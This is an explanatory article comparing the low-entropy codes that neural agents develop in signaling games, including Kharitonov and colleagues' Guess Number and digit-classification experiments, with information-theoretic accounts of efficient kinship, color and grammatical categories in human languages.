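# Entropy Minimization in Codes Invented by Neural Agents, Compared with Efficiency in Human Language

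## What is an emergent code, and how is its entropy measured?

An emergent code is a mapping from inputs to messages that artificial agents develop while they learn a task together, with no human language to copy. The agents are usually neural networks that start with random parameters, so their first messages mean nothing, and a usable code appears only during training (Galke and Raviv, 2024, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*). Researchers study these codes partly in the hope of building machines that can communicate with people, and partly for what they may reveal about how language evolved. In several experiments, the codes carried little more information than the task required, although the training objective did not reward simplicity. Human languages also appear to trade simplicity against accuracy, and some researchers suspect a common cause. Whether they are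 right depends a good deal on the precise definitions of "information" and "required" in these experiments.

### Lewis's signaling game

The experiments descend from a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in his book *Convention* (1969). Lewis was answering an old puzzle. Word meanings look conventional, yet people could hardly have met to agree on the first ones, since they would have needed a language to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives W. V. Quine's version of the worry: "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" Lewis replied that a convention can arise without any agreement, explicit or tacit, as the solution to a coordination problem that people face repeatedly.

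Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, states the game formally. Nature picks one of several states of the world. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and picks an act. Each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning of their own. Lewis called a pair of strategies a signaling system if it leads to the correct act in every state. For example, the sender might use signal 3 for state 1, and the receiver would then answer signal 3 with act 1. Shuffling the signals gives another system that works equally well, so a game with three states and three signals has six of them.

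The game also has worse equilibria. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender sends the same signal in every state, the receiver always picks the act that suits the most probable state, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. With three or more states, pooling can also be partial, with the sender using one signal for two states. Skyrms replaced Lewis's rational players with natural selection or simple learning, as Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) explain in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, and under those dynamics a non-negligible share of starting points leads to partial pooling even with three equally likely states. The shared payoff penalizes a code that carries too little information but not one that carries too much.

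### The neural version

In the neural version, two networks take the place of the two strategies. The sender network receives an input X and assigns a probability to every symbol in a fixed vocabulary. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols in its main experiments. The receiver network gets the message M and, in some games, its own input Y. It produces an output O, which a loss function compares with the correct answer L. The networks share this loss, and the researchers don't specify which symbol should stand for which input. When messages can be longer than one symbol, the sender produces one symbol at a time until it emits an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

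Much of this work uses EGG, a toolkit that Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues released in 2019 to make such games easier to build. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) still uses an EGG game, with two agents and a single message, and calls this setup about as "vanilla" as any in the literature.

Two kinds of game are the most common. *Emergent Language*, a 2024 survey by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, lists 86 of the 181 publications it covers under referential games and 32 under reconstruction games, with some in both lists. In a referential game (also known as a discrimination game), the receiver sees several candidates and must pick out the sender's target. In a reconstruction game, the receiver sees no candidates and must produce the sender's input or some value derived from it, such as the class of an image.

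How much information a message must carry depends on the game. In a referential game, the message only has to distinguish the target from the distractors shown with it, using any feature on which they differ. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved that a code can be optimal in such a game even if the inputs that share a message have nothing in common. They also proved that this cannot happen in a reconstruction game whose loss is the squared distance between output and target, provided the receiver can compute any function of the message. The receiver's best output for a message is then the average of all inputs that share it, and the remaining loss is the spread of those inputs around their average, so an optimal sender groups similar inputs together. The reconstruction game is also convenient for measuring entropy because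 the experimenter can fix in advance exactly how many bits the receiver lacks.

### Entropy and the task minimum

The entropy of the messages is

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

where p(m) is the share of inputs for which the sender uses message m. It is the average number of bits needed to specify which message was sent. Four equally frequent messages give 2 bits, and a sender that always uses the same symbol gives 0. The conditional entropy

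H(M|Y) = −Σ p(m, y) log₂ p(m|y)

is the uncertainty about the message that remains, on average, for someone who already has Y. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M) = H(M) − H(M|X).

Mutual information can be built up from Skyrms's notion of what a single signal conveys. For each state, take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the state's probability after the signal and its probability before. If a signal rules out all but one of four equally likely states, the entry for the remaining state is 2 bits. Mutual information is the average of these entries over all pairs of signals and states, weighted by how often they occur together. A pooling equilibrium carries 0 bits. With three equally likely states, a partial pooling code that uses one signal for two of them carries about 0.92 bits, and a signaling system carries log₂ 3,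 or about 1.58 bits.

If the sender is deterministic, meaning that the same input always yields the same message, then H(M|X) is zero and the entropy of the messages, H(M), equals the information they carry about the input, I(X;M).

How low can it go? Kharitonov and colleagues answer with a chain of inequalities that holds for any pair of deterministic agents that solve their task:

H(X) ≥ H(M) ≥ H(M|Y) ≥ H(L|Y).

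- **H(X) ≥ H(M).** The message is a function of the input, so the pair (X, M) contains no more uncertainty than X alone: H(X, M) = H(X). The same joint entropy also equals H(M) + H(X|M), and H(X|M) cannot be negative. The two sides are equal only if every input has a message to itself.
- **H(M) ≥ H(M|Y).** The difference between them is I(M;Y), which is never negative. Equality requires messages that are statistically independent of what the receiver already has.
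- **H(M|Y) ≥ H(L|Y).** Hold Y fixed. The receiver's output is now a function of the message alone, so the first argument applies again and gives H(M|Y) ≥ H(O|Y). Success means that O equals L. Trained networks make occasional mistakes, so in practice this last step holds only approximately.

The right-hand end, H(L|Y), is the task minimum, which is the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains after the receiver sees its own input. No successful code can have lower entropy. In games built from uniformly random bits, some code reaches this minimum exactly, but in other games that may not be possible.

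A little algebra shows what the excess consists of. For a successful pair,

H(M) − H(L|Y) = I(M;Y) + H(M|L,Y).

The first term counts bits that repeat information the receiver already has. The second counts variation in the message that does not affect the answer, such as using two symbols where one would do.

If the receiver has no input of its own and must reproduce the whole of X, the task minimum is H(X), so the two ends of the chain are equal and the code's entropy cannot be reduced without failing the task. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) show in *Emergent Communication* that when the receiver has adapted perfectly to the sender, the loss in such a game is H(X|M) = H(X) − I(X;M), so training rewards the sender for conveying as much as possible. Whether a code is economical is an open question only when the task requires less information than the sender has, either because the receiver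 holds part of the answer or because the answer is coarser than the input.

### Three codes for one task

In one example, the sender has a number from 0 to 7, drawn uniformly at random and written as three bits. The receiver has only the last bit and must output the whole number. H(X) is 3 bits, and the task minimum H(L|Y) is 2 bits. The table gives three codes for this task, with letters standing for symbols.

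| Number | Receiver's bit | 4-symbol code | 6-symbol code | 8-symbol code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | a | a | a |
| 001 | 1 | a | a | b |
| 010 | 0 | b | b | c |
| 011 | 1 | b | b | d |
| 100 | 0 | c | c | e |
| 101 | 1 | c | d | f |
| 110 | 0 | d | e | g |
| 111 | 1 | d | f | h |

In the 4-symbol code, each symbol has probability 1/4, so the entropy is 2 bits. The 8-symbol code gives every number its own symbol and has an entropy of 3 bits. In the 6-symbol code, two symbols have probability 1/4 and four have probability 1/8, so the entropy is 2 × ¼ × 2 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2.5 bits.

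All three codes solve the task. When two numbers share a symbol, the receiver can tell them apart using its own bit, so its output can always be right and the loss can fall to zero. By an extension of the argument from Rita and colleagues, the loss with a perfectly adapted receiver is H(L|M,Y), the uncertainty about the answer given both the message and the receiver's bit. This is zero for every successful code, whatever its entropy.

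A code solves the task if the four even numbers get four different symbols and the four odd numbers do too. With a vocabulary of eight symbols, 2,822,400 codes meet that condition, and one in 70 of them reaches the 2-bit minimum. With 1,024 symbols, about 98 percent of successful codes give all eight numbers different symbols and so have the full 3 bits of entropy. Training does not pick codes uniformly at random, so these figures don't predict what networks will do. But solving the task is very weak evidence that a code has low entropy. The loss of the finished code doesn't favor low entropy, so any tendency agents have toward the minimum must come from something else.

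A code can also have low entropy without being orderly. The 4-symbol code in the table follows a simple rule, which is to ignore the last bit. But a code could pair each even number with any odd number, say 000 with 111 and 010 with 001, and still work with four symbols. There are 24 such pairings, and all of them have an entropy of 2 bits.

### Training through a discrete channel

Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. This doesn't work through a discrete message. A small change in the sender's parameters usually leaves the chosen symbol unchanged and occasionally switches it to another, so there is no useful gradient. Researchers get around this in two main ways.

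One is to make the message slightly continuous during training. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known method of sampling: add random noise g, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each symbol's probability, and take the symbol with the highest total. This yields each symbol with exactly its assigned probability. They then replace the all-or-nothing choice with a smooth one:

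yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ).

The result is a list of weights, one for each symbol in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. The receiver gets this blend instead of a single symbol, and the gradient of the loss can pass back through the blend to the sender. The temperature τ sets how closely the blend resembles one symbol. Suppose three symbols have totals of 1, 0.5 and 0 after the noise is added. At τ = 0.1 the weights are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, which is effectively a discrete symbol. At τ = 1 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at τ = 10 they are nearly equal.

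Low temperatures make the gradients erratic, so Jang and colleagues suggest starting with a high temperature and lowering it toward a small value above zero. They also describe a "straight-through" variant, which passes on a discrete symbol but computes the gradient as if it had passed on the blend.

REINFORCE, the other method, keeps the message discrete from the start. The sender samples a symbol, the receiver acts on it, and training then adjusts the probability of that symbol according to the outcome. The estimate of the gradient is

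E[(loss − b) ∇ log P(M, O)],

where b is a baseline, commonly the running average of past losses. Symbols followed by a loss below the average become more probable, and symbols followed by a loss above it become less so. The method works even if the loss is simply right or wrong, with no gradations. Its weakness is noise, because each update rests on the symbols that happened to come up. On one of the prediction tasks that Jang and colleagues used to compare methods, plain REINFORCE ended with a test loss of 73.1 and Gumbel-Softmax with 59.0. A hybrid reduces the noise by using REINFORCE for the sender only and ordinary backpropagation for the receiver.

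REINFORCE can also get stuck, since it learns only about symbols that the sender tries. Researchers commonly add entropy regularization, a term that rewards the sender for spreading its probability over several symbols for each input. Kharitonov and colleagues found that a small amount was crucial for training to succeed and that a large amount prevented the agents from communicating at all. The term directly discourages economical codes. In the 3-bit game with eight symbols, a sender could assign two interchangeable symbols to each of its four messages and choose between them at random. The receiver would still always be right, and the sender would earn extra reward for the randomness. Its message entropy would be 3 bits, although the messages would convey only 2 bits about the input.

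This is one reason why researchers usually remove the sender's randomness before measuring. At test time the sender picks its most probable symbol for each input, which is called greedy selection. This makes the sender deterministic, as the chain of inequalities assumes, so H(M) and I(X;M) are equal again. Greedy selection can still leave synonyms in the code. If the coin-tossing sender slightly favors one symbol for 000 and its synonym for 001, greedy selection keeps both, and the measured entropy is above the minimum.

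To measure entropy in a small game, the experimenter runs every possible input through the sender, counts how often each message occurs, and applies the formula for H(M). Images are too numerous to enumerate, so the experimenter uses a held-out sample instead. A message of several symbols counts as one unit, so "ab" and "ba" are different messages. Estimates from a sample tend to be too low when there are many distinct messages and few inputs. This problem is small for single-symbol messages from a vocabulary of a thousand and larger for long strings.

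## What does it mean to say that human languages are efficient?

In a reconstruction game, the experimenter decides what the receiver must get right, so the code can be measured against a definite minimum. People talking about their relatives or colors have no such fixed task. They can be vague or precise, and a vocabulary with more distinctions allows more precision but takes more effort to learn and use. When researchers call a language efficient, they usually mean that its vocabulary in some area of meaning is about as informative as a vocabulary of that complexity can be.

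### Least effort

The idea goes back to the linguist George Kingsley Zipf's *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* (1949). Zipf reasoned that speakers and listeners save effort in opposite ways. Speakers would do best with a few easy words, or in the extreme case a single word for everything. Listeners would prefer a distinct word for each meaning, so that they don't have to work out which one the speaker had in mind. (Zipf also described the law of abbreviation, by which more frequent words tend to be shorter, but that concerns word length rather than how many meanings share a word.) In current terms, speakers bias a system towards simplicity and listeners bias it towards informativity (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022, *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*).

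The principle is hard to test when stated this way, because every vocabulary is some compromise between using a single word for everything and having a separate word for each thing. A test needs a measure of each kind of effort and a set of alternative vocabularies that people could have used but don't.

### Kinship terms

Charles Kemp and Terry Regier ran such a test on family terms in 2012. Languages differ a good deal in these terms. In Vietnamese, for example, the word for an aunt depends on which parent she is a sister of and whether she is older or younger than that parent (*On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming*, 2025). But the variation has limits. Many languages have different words for grandmother and grandfather, and far fewer have different words for the mother's mother and the father's mother.

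Kemp and Regier used records of 487 languages, each with a complete set of terms for 56 relatives, 24 of a female speaker and 32 of a male one. In theory there are about 10⁵⁵ ways to sort 56 relatives into categories. These languages used 410 of them.

To measure complexity, Kemp and Regier wrote each kinship system as a list of definitions built from a few basic concepts, such as "parent" and "female", and counted the rules in the shortest list. A mother is a parent who is female, and a grandmother is the mother of a parent. English needs 15 rules. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States with different words for a man's and a woman's grandchildren, needs 24. To measure informativeness, they calculated how many bits of information a listener still lacks after hearing a term. If a speaker is equally likely to mean either grandmother, "my grandmother" leaves the listener 1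 bit short. They averaged this number over all relatives, giving more weight to those that people mention more often in English and German text.

Grandparents show how the two measures interact. Assume that a language already has words for mother and father, and that all four grandparents come up equally often. One word for all of them takes one rule ("parent of a parent") and leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about which one is meant. Separate words for grandmother and grandfather take two rules and leave 1 bit. Four separate words take four rules and leave none. The first split therefore removes one bit for one extra rule, and the second removes one bit for two. A system with one word for the mother's mother and father's father and another for the other two grandparents would also leave 1 bit but take six rules, because each word needs a rule for each relative and a third to join them. The counts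 don't explain everything, since splitting grandparents by side of the family takes two rules and leaves 1 bit, just as splitting them by sex does.

Most of the real systems lay close to the frontier, meaning few possible systems were simpler without being less informative, or more informative without being more complex. Kemp and Regier also scrambled each real system, for instance by swapping its words for grandparents with its words for grandchildren. The original usually beat the scrambled version and rarely lost to it. In Bower's report for *Science News*, Kemp calls the result "a near-perfect trade-off between simplicity and usefulness."

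The psycholinguist Stephen Levinson (2012) commented that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship systems. Descent also complicates the statistics, because languages that inherited the same system are not independent evidence. Kemp and Regier's data left out closely related languages with similar systems, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. They also accepted that customs of marriage and residence influence kin terms, and suggested that these customs help determine which of the near-optimal systems a society uses.

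### The information bottleneck

Counting rules works for family terms because people can define relatives by a few logical concepts, but it is much less natural for colors, which shade into one another. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) replaced the rule count with a measure that doesn't depend on the subject matter. The measure comes from the information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek published in 1999 for compressing one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another.

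In their model, a speaker wants to communicate about an object U, such as a color. The speaker is not quite certain which object it is, so what the speaker has in mind is a probability distribution over objects, x(u). This distribution is the meaning, X. Someone thinking of a certain turquoise gives that shade the most weight and its neighbors some. The speaker then chooses a word M with probability q(m|x), which lets different speakers, or the same speaker on different days, use different words for one meaning. The listener is ideal. On hearing a word, the listener averages all the meanings it might express, weighted by how likely each is:

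x̂ₘ(u) = Σₓ p(x|m) x(u).

The complexity of the naming system is I(X;M), the number of bits that words carry about meanings. If every meaning always gets the same word, this equals the entropy of the words, H(M), just as it does for a deterministic sender. The accuracy is I(U;M), the number of bits that words carry about the objects themselves. Accuracy falls short of its maximum by exactly the average mismatch between what the speaker had in mind and what the listener reconstructs:

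I(U;X) − I(U;M) = average of D[x‖x̂ₘ], where D[x‖x̂ₘ] = Σᵤ x(u) log₂ (x(u)/x̂ₘ(u)).

The mismatch D is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

An efficient system makes the following quantity as small as possible:

I(X;M) − β I(U;M).

The number β sets the weight given to accuracy. The word depends on the object only through the speaker's meaning, so the information it carries about the object, I(U;M), can't exceed the information it carries about the meaning, I(X;M). When β is 1 or less, the quantity being minimized therefore can't fall below zero, which a system with a single word for everything already achieves. As β rises above 1, the accuracy gained by making distinctions begins to outweigh the added complexity, and as β grows without limit, the best system has a separate word for every meaning.

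Plotting the accuracy of the best systems against their complexity gives a curve that no naming system can exceed. *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) interprets β as the number of extra bits of complexity that a system on the curve needs to gain one more bit of accuracy.

The best systems also have blurred categories. They satisfy

q(m|x) ∝ q(m) 2^(−β D[x‖x̂ₘ]),

so a speaker favors words that are common and words that would mislead the listener little, but doesn't always pick the same one. This is a point in the theory's favor, because people do disagree about what to call a borderline color, and such disagreement might otherwise look like waste.

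### An example with four colors

Suppose there are only four colors, light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue, and speakers need to mention them equally often. A speaker thinking of one color assigns probability 3/4 to that color and 1/4 to the other shade of the same hue. Before hearing anything, the listener has 2 bits of uncertainty about the color.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 8 |
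|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | −0.51 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −7.51 |

The word "red" leaves the listener with two equally likely shades, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the accuracy is 1 bit. With four words, the only uncertainty left is the speaker's own 0.81 bits, so the accuracy is 1.19 bits, the highest any vocabulary can reach. "Light" is much less informative than "red" because it leaves a probability of 3/8 on each light color and 1/8 on each dark one, or 1.81 bits of uncertainty.

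The two-word systems are equally complex, although one follows the natural grouping of the colors and the other cuts across it. In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) point out that whenever each meaning always gets the same word, complexity depends only on how often speakers use each word, and the shape of the categories matters only for accuracy. Counting rules would make an odd grouping more complex. Synonyms that speakers pick at random, like the coin-tossing sender's spare symbols, also add nothing to the complexity measure I(X;M), although children would have to learn them all.

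Moving from one word to "red" and "blue" adds 1 bit of complexity and 1 bit of accuracy, so it is worthwhile when β exceeds 1. Moving to four words adds another bit of complexity but only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only when β exceeds about 5.3.

That last threshold assumes that each color always gets the same word. If speakers can vary the word they use for a color, the second distinction starts to be worthwhile at β = 4. At β = 5, for example, four fixed words are not worth the added complexity. But speakers could call light red by its own word 88 percent of the time and by the word for dark red the rest of the time, and likewise for the other colors. Compared with using only "red" and "blue", this adds 0.48 bits of complexity and 0.11 bits of accuracy, which is just worthwhile at this β.

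Under fixed naming, a system with one word for light red and another for the other three colors has a complexity of 0.81 bits and an accuracy of 0.41. No fixed-word system that simple is more accurate, but it is not the best choice at any β, because either one word for all four colors or the pair "red" and "blue" always scores better. Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022) found many such cases in *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck*. A language could therefore be as accurate as fixed naming allows at its complexity and still lie well below the curve.

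### Color naming in the world's languages

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from nonindustrialized societies named 330 color chips, and on similar data for English. They estimated each language's naming probabilities from the share of speakers who used each word for each chip. They represented a chip's meaning as a bell-shaped distribution around it in CIELAB, a color space in which distance roughly matches perceived difference. The distribution's width corresponded to a color difference that people can comfortably see.

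The model also requires an estimate of how often people talk about each color, which nobody has measured for these languages. The researchers inferred these frequencies from the naming data and averaged them over languages. To reduce the risk of circularity, they estimated the frequencies from four fifths of the languages and tested the model on the rest, repeating this so that each language was tested once. They left out 15 of the survey's languages for lack of data.

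For each language, they found the β at which it came closest to the best possible score, then divided the remaining gap by β to express it in bits of accuracy. The fitted β averaged 1.03 (standard deviation 0.01), and the gap averaged 0.18 bits. A shorter paper by the same researchers, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), makes the gap easier to interpret by also comparing each language with the best system of exactly the same complexity. The languages again fell 0.18 bits short in accuracy.

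A β of 1.03 means that accuracy is weighted only slightly more than simplicity. In the example with four colors, it would favor naming "red" and "blue" but not their shades. The curve is also steepest at this β, where another bit of complexity adds about 0.97 bits of accuracy.

A language can lie near the curve without dividing up colors in the way the best system does. To compare the two, the researchers used a measure called gNID. Imagine a speaker of each system naming the same randomly chosen color. If M₁ and M₂ are their words, and M₁′ and M₂′ are the words of a second speaker of each system, then

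gNID = 1 − I(M₁;M₂) / max{I(M₁;M₁′), I(M₂;M₂′)}.

The measure of dissimilarity between two systems is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the words of one reveal nothing about the words of the other. It averaged 0.18 between each language and its matching optimal system.

An older model, which measured complexity by the number of words, did much worse, with a gNID of 0.47, because it predicts sharp categories. When the researchers kept only the most common word for each chip, the two models were about equally close to the data (0.31 and 0.32). The information bottleneck therefore does better on this measure because it predicts how people vary in the words they use.

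The researchers also asked whether any sensible system would have scored well. *Systematicity between Forms and Meanings across Languages Supports Efficient Communication* (2026) explains that if attested systems consistently achieve better trade-offs than counterfactual ones, this indicates that communicative efficiency has shaped them. In the color study, the researchers created counterfactuals by rotating each language's categories around the color wheel, so that, say, its word for red covered oranges instead. Ninety-three percent of languages scored better than all 39 of their rotated versions. Rotation is a fairly narrow test, however, since some randomly built systems also score as efficient.

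The results also depend on how frequent each color is assumed to be. Treating all colors as equally frequent raised the gap to the curve only from 0.18 to 0.24, but it more than doubled the gNID, to 0.39. The evidence that languages are near the curve is therefore stronger than the evidence that they resemble the particular systems on it.

The curve also suggests how color vocabularies developed. As β rises from 1, new categories appear one after another, in roughly the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the growth of color vocabularies, which begins with dark and light and then red. Near each transition, the theory predicts weak agreement on the new category. For blue, this should happen at a β between about 1.026 and 1.033, and speakers of several languages in that range do disagree about blues. The theory clearly fails on yellow, which it predicts will emerge first,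 whereas the simplest vocabularies in the survey have black, white and red, with no dominant yellow.

### Containers and grammatical markers

Researchers have reported efficient systems in several other areas of meaning, though not always with the same measures. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication* (2023) lists names for seasons, indefinite pronouns such as "someone", modal words such as "must", and numerals, as well as kinship and containers.

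Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, applied the information bottleneck to Dutch and French names for 192 household containers. Containers have no standard similarity space like the one for colors, so they estimated meanings from how 65 Dutch speakers sorted pictures into piles. The fitted β was about 1.2. The gap to the information bottleneck curve was 0.16 for Dutch and 0.18 for French, against averages of 0.29 and 0.31 for 10,000 systems per language that kept the real pattern of word use but shuffled the containers. Both languages were closer to the curve than every shuffled system. They also closely resembled their optimal systems, with a gNID of 0.11, against more than 0.55 for the shuffled ones. But the two languages are closely related, and only Dutch speakers did the sorting.

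In *The forms and meanings of grammatical markers support efficient communication*, Mollica, Bacon and colleagues (2021) studied how 37 languages mark number, 157 mark tense and 184 mark evidentiality, which is the source of the speaker's information, such as sight or hearsay. They compared each system's complexity and information loss with the frontier of optimal trade-offs between the two. Russian's number system, which distinguishes singular from plural, has a complexity of 0.94 bits and lies only 0.01 from the frontier. Most attested systems were closer to the frontier than unattested ones, and the statistical evidence was strong for number and tense but weaker for evidentiality.

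Hixkaryana and Turkish are exceptions. Hixkaryana has three past tenses but a single category for present and future, and lies 0.21 from the frontier. Turkish, at 0.23, distinguishes events the speaker saw from all others, grouping what was heard or felt with inference and hearsay. Mollica and colleagues had assumed that languages should separate perception from reasoning before separating sight from the other senses. Turkish may be inefficient, or that assumption may be wrong. There is little independent evidence to decide the matter, since the evidentiality frequencies came from a single collection of texts in Cuzco Quechua.

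### Which point on the curve, and by what route

The theory defines a curve of efficient systems but gives no reason to prefer one point on it to another. Pirahã has no obligatory number marking, so its number system has zero complexity, conveys nothing, and lies exactly on Mollica and colleagues' frontier. Its speakers can presumably convey quantity in other ways. At the other extreme, a language with a separate word for each of the 330 color chips would also be efficient, but no known language comes close to that. Efficiency alone doesn't explain two facts that Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) note in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*: human color vocabularies all correspond to values of β between 1 and 1.14, and even two-word systems are extremely rare.

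Languages may differ partly because their speakers need to talk about different things. Efficiency studies nearly always assume the same needs everywhere, as Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik observe, because data for individual cultures are lacking. This assumption could make a language look more or less efficient than it is for its own speakers.

A language's position near the curve also doesn't show how it got there. The best direct evidence on change comes from Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, whose color terms researchers recorded twice, 40 years apart. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik recount that the language gained color terms, made finer distinctions, and stayed nearly optimal over that time, whereas a language under no pressure to be efficient might have drifted away from the curve. However, this evidence covers only one language over a short time.

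Languages may become efficient through at least two processes, learning and use, and researchers dispute their relative importance. Children may simplify the language they hear, and small changes can accumulate over generations. People who keep misunderstanding each other also have a reason to adjust their words. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an argument that learners push language only towards simplicity, so the pressure to be informative must come from use. This is consistent with an experiment on case marking, cited by Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, in which participants developed efficient systems when they had to communicate, but not from learning alone. Efficiency might also arise without careful learning or deliberate adjustment. In a 2026 simulation by Nathaniel Imel and colleagues, populations of agents developed efficient categories for numbers merely by imitating one another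 imprecisely while playing signaling games.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik classify most of this work as "how-possibly" explanation. It shows that general pressures could have produced the patterns in human vocabularies, without establishing that they did.

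## Do agents' codes settle near the lowest entropy the task allows?

Experimenters can vary how much information a game requires and see whether the entropy of the code changes with it. Kharitonov and colleagues did this in two small games and found that it does. The evidence from larger games is more mixed, partly because few of them have an exact minimum entropy to compare with.

### Guess Number

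The first game is a larger version of the earlier three-bit example. The sender sees a number from 0 to 255, drawn uniformly at random and written as eight bits. The receiver sees the last k of these bits and must output all eight. The message must supply the other 8 − k bits, so that is the task minimum. The researchers ran nine versions, with k from 0 to 8. The sender's input has an entropy of 8 bits in all of them.

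Both networks are small. The sender passes its eight bits through a hidden layer of 10 units and then assigns a probability to each of 1,024 symbols. The receiver converts the message into 10 numbers and its own bits into another 10, combines them in a layer of 20 units, and outputs a value for every bit. When the sender learned by REINFORCE, alone or in the hybrid with backpropagation, the researchers tripled the size of the hidden layers because this made training more reliable.

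They repeated each version many times with different settings and random seeds. With Gumbel-Softmax, for instance, five temperatures, two learning rates and four seeds gave 40 runs per version. They analyzed only the successful runs, meaning those with accuracy above 99 percent. More than half of the runs succeeded with Gumbel-Softmax and with the hybrid, but only about a fifth did with REINFORCE alone.

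With all three training methods, message entropy stayed close to the minimum the task allows whenever the receiver lacked at least one bit, and it rose with each additional bit the receiver lacked. When the receiver lacked a single bit, the agents' codes had an entropy close to 1 bit. A code that assigned symbols to the 256 numbers at random would have an entropy of about 7.8 bits, however much the receiver already knew.

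### Image Classification

In the second game, the sender sees two handwritten digits side by side, taken from the MNIST dataset. The receiver sees no image and must name the two-digit number's class, which is the remainder after dividing it by 2, 4, 10, 20, 25, 50 or 100. With two classes, the receiver has to say whether the number is odd or even. With ten it needs only the last digit, and with 100 it needs the whole number. The classes are equally large, so the task minimum is the base-2 logarithm of their number, which runs from 1 bit for two classes to 6.64 bits for 100. The vocabulary of 1,024 symbols allows up to 10 bits.

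The sender uses a small image-recognition network, LeNet-1, to turn the picture into 400 numbers, then uses them to choose a symbol. The receiver turns the symbol into 400 numbers and chooses a class. Only Gumbel-Softmax trained these larger networks consistently. About 80 percent of runs passed the success threshold of 98 percent accuracy on images the agents had not seen in training. There were 15 runs for each number of classes, so each result rests on about a dozen successful runs.

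Here too the entropy rose with the number of classes, tended to be close to the minimum, and stayed well below 10 bits. Kharitonov and colleagues suggest that the sender classifies the image itself and passes on the label, instead of describing the image and leaving the receiver to classify it. (Codes could even fall slightly below the minimum, because the threshold tolerates some errors. With 100 classes, an error rate of 2 percent allows up to 0.27 bits less.)

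The agents largely avoided two kinds of excess entropy, one in each game. In Guess Number, the correct answer is the sender's whole input, so a deterministic sender has only one message for each answer. Any excess must therefore come from the sender repeating information about bits the receiver already has. In Image Classification, the receiver has no input of its own, so any excess must come from using several symbols for one class, such as one symbol for 13 and another for 33 when only the last digit matters.

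### When the receiver already knows the answer

The exception is the version of Guess Number in which the receiver sees all eight bits. The minimum entropy is then zero, and the simplest code would use the same symbol for every number. The trained senders' messages carried considerably more information than the task required.

Kharitonov and colleagues suspected that receivers that already had all the bits were ignoring the messages. To check, they shuffled the messages for all 256 numbers and gave them to the receiver along with its own unshuffled bits. Shuffling preserves the frequency of each message, and so H(M), but destroys any connection between a message and its number. Accuracy barely fell. In the other versions, where the receivers lacked some bits, they did depend on the messages, since shuffling reduced accuracy to about the level that their own bits allowed. That level is one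 in two for a receiver lacking one bit and one in eight for a receiver lacking three.

Kharitonov and colleagues conclude that nothing pushes the sender's entropy down in this case because no communication takes place. Their finding therefore applies only to messages that the receiver uses. Message entropy describes the sender alone, so it can't distinguish a wasteful code from an ignored one. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) cites a similar problem in a 2019 study by Ryan Lowe and colleagues, where measures of the sender's consistency could be high even when the messages had no effect on the receiver. Any study of entropy in a new game therefore needs something like the shuffling test.

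### Vocabulary, receiver and message length

Three further experiments tested whether the result depended on details of the setup.

The first test varied the vocabulary size to check whether the codes had stayed small only because 1,024 symbols left limited room for waste. Results differed little across vocabularies of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 symbols in Guess Number and 512, 1,024 and 2,048 in Image Classification.

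The second concerned the receiver in Image Classification. If the receiver were too simple to work out the class from a detailed message, the sender would have to do so, and the low entropy would only reflect the receiver's weakness. Adding two hidden layers of 400 units to the receiver did not change the pattern, although entropy was slightly higher on average with 2, 10 and 20 classes. The worry was limited anyway, because when a message is a single symbol, even the simple receiver can learn a separate answer for each symbol. So the control mainly shows that a deeper receiver doesn't make richer codes much more likely to develop. The researchers did not repeat it for Guess Number, where a weak receiver would probably favor wasteful codes, because reading the whole number off the message is simpler than combining the message with the bits the receiver already has.

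In the third experiment, agents could send messages of several symbols in Guess Number. Both agents used a GRU, a recurrent network that writes or reads a message one symbol at a time, and the researchers trained them with the hybrid method. The entropy of whole messages again rose with the number of bits that the receiver lacked, but it was further above the minimum when the agents had longer messages or a larger vocabulary. Preliminary runs with Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave similar results.

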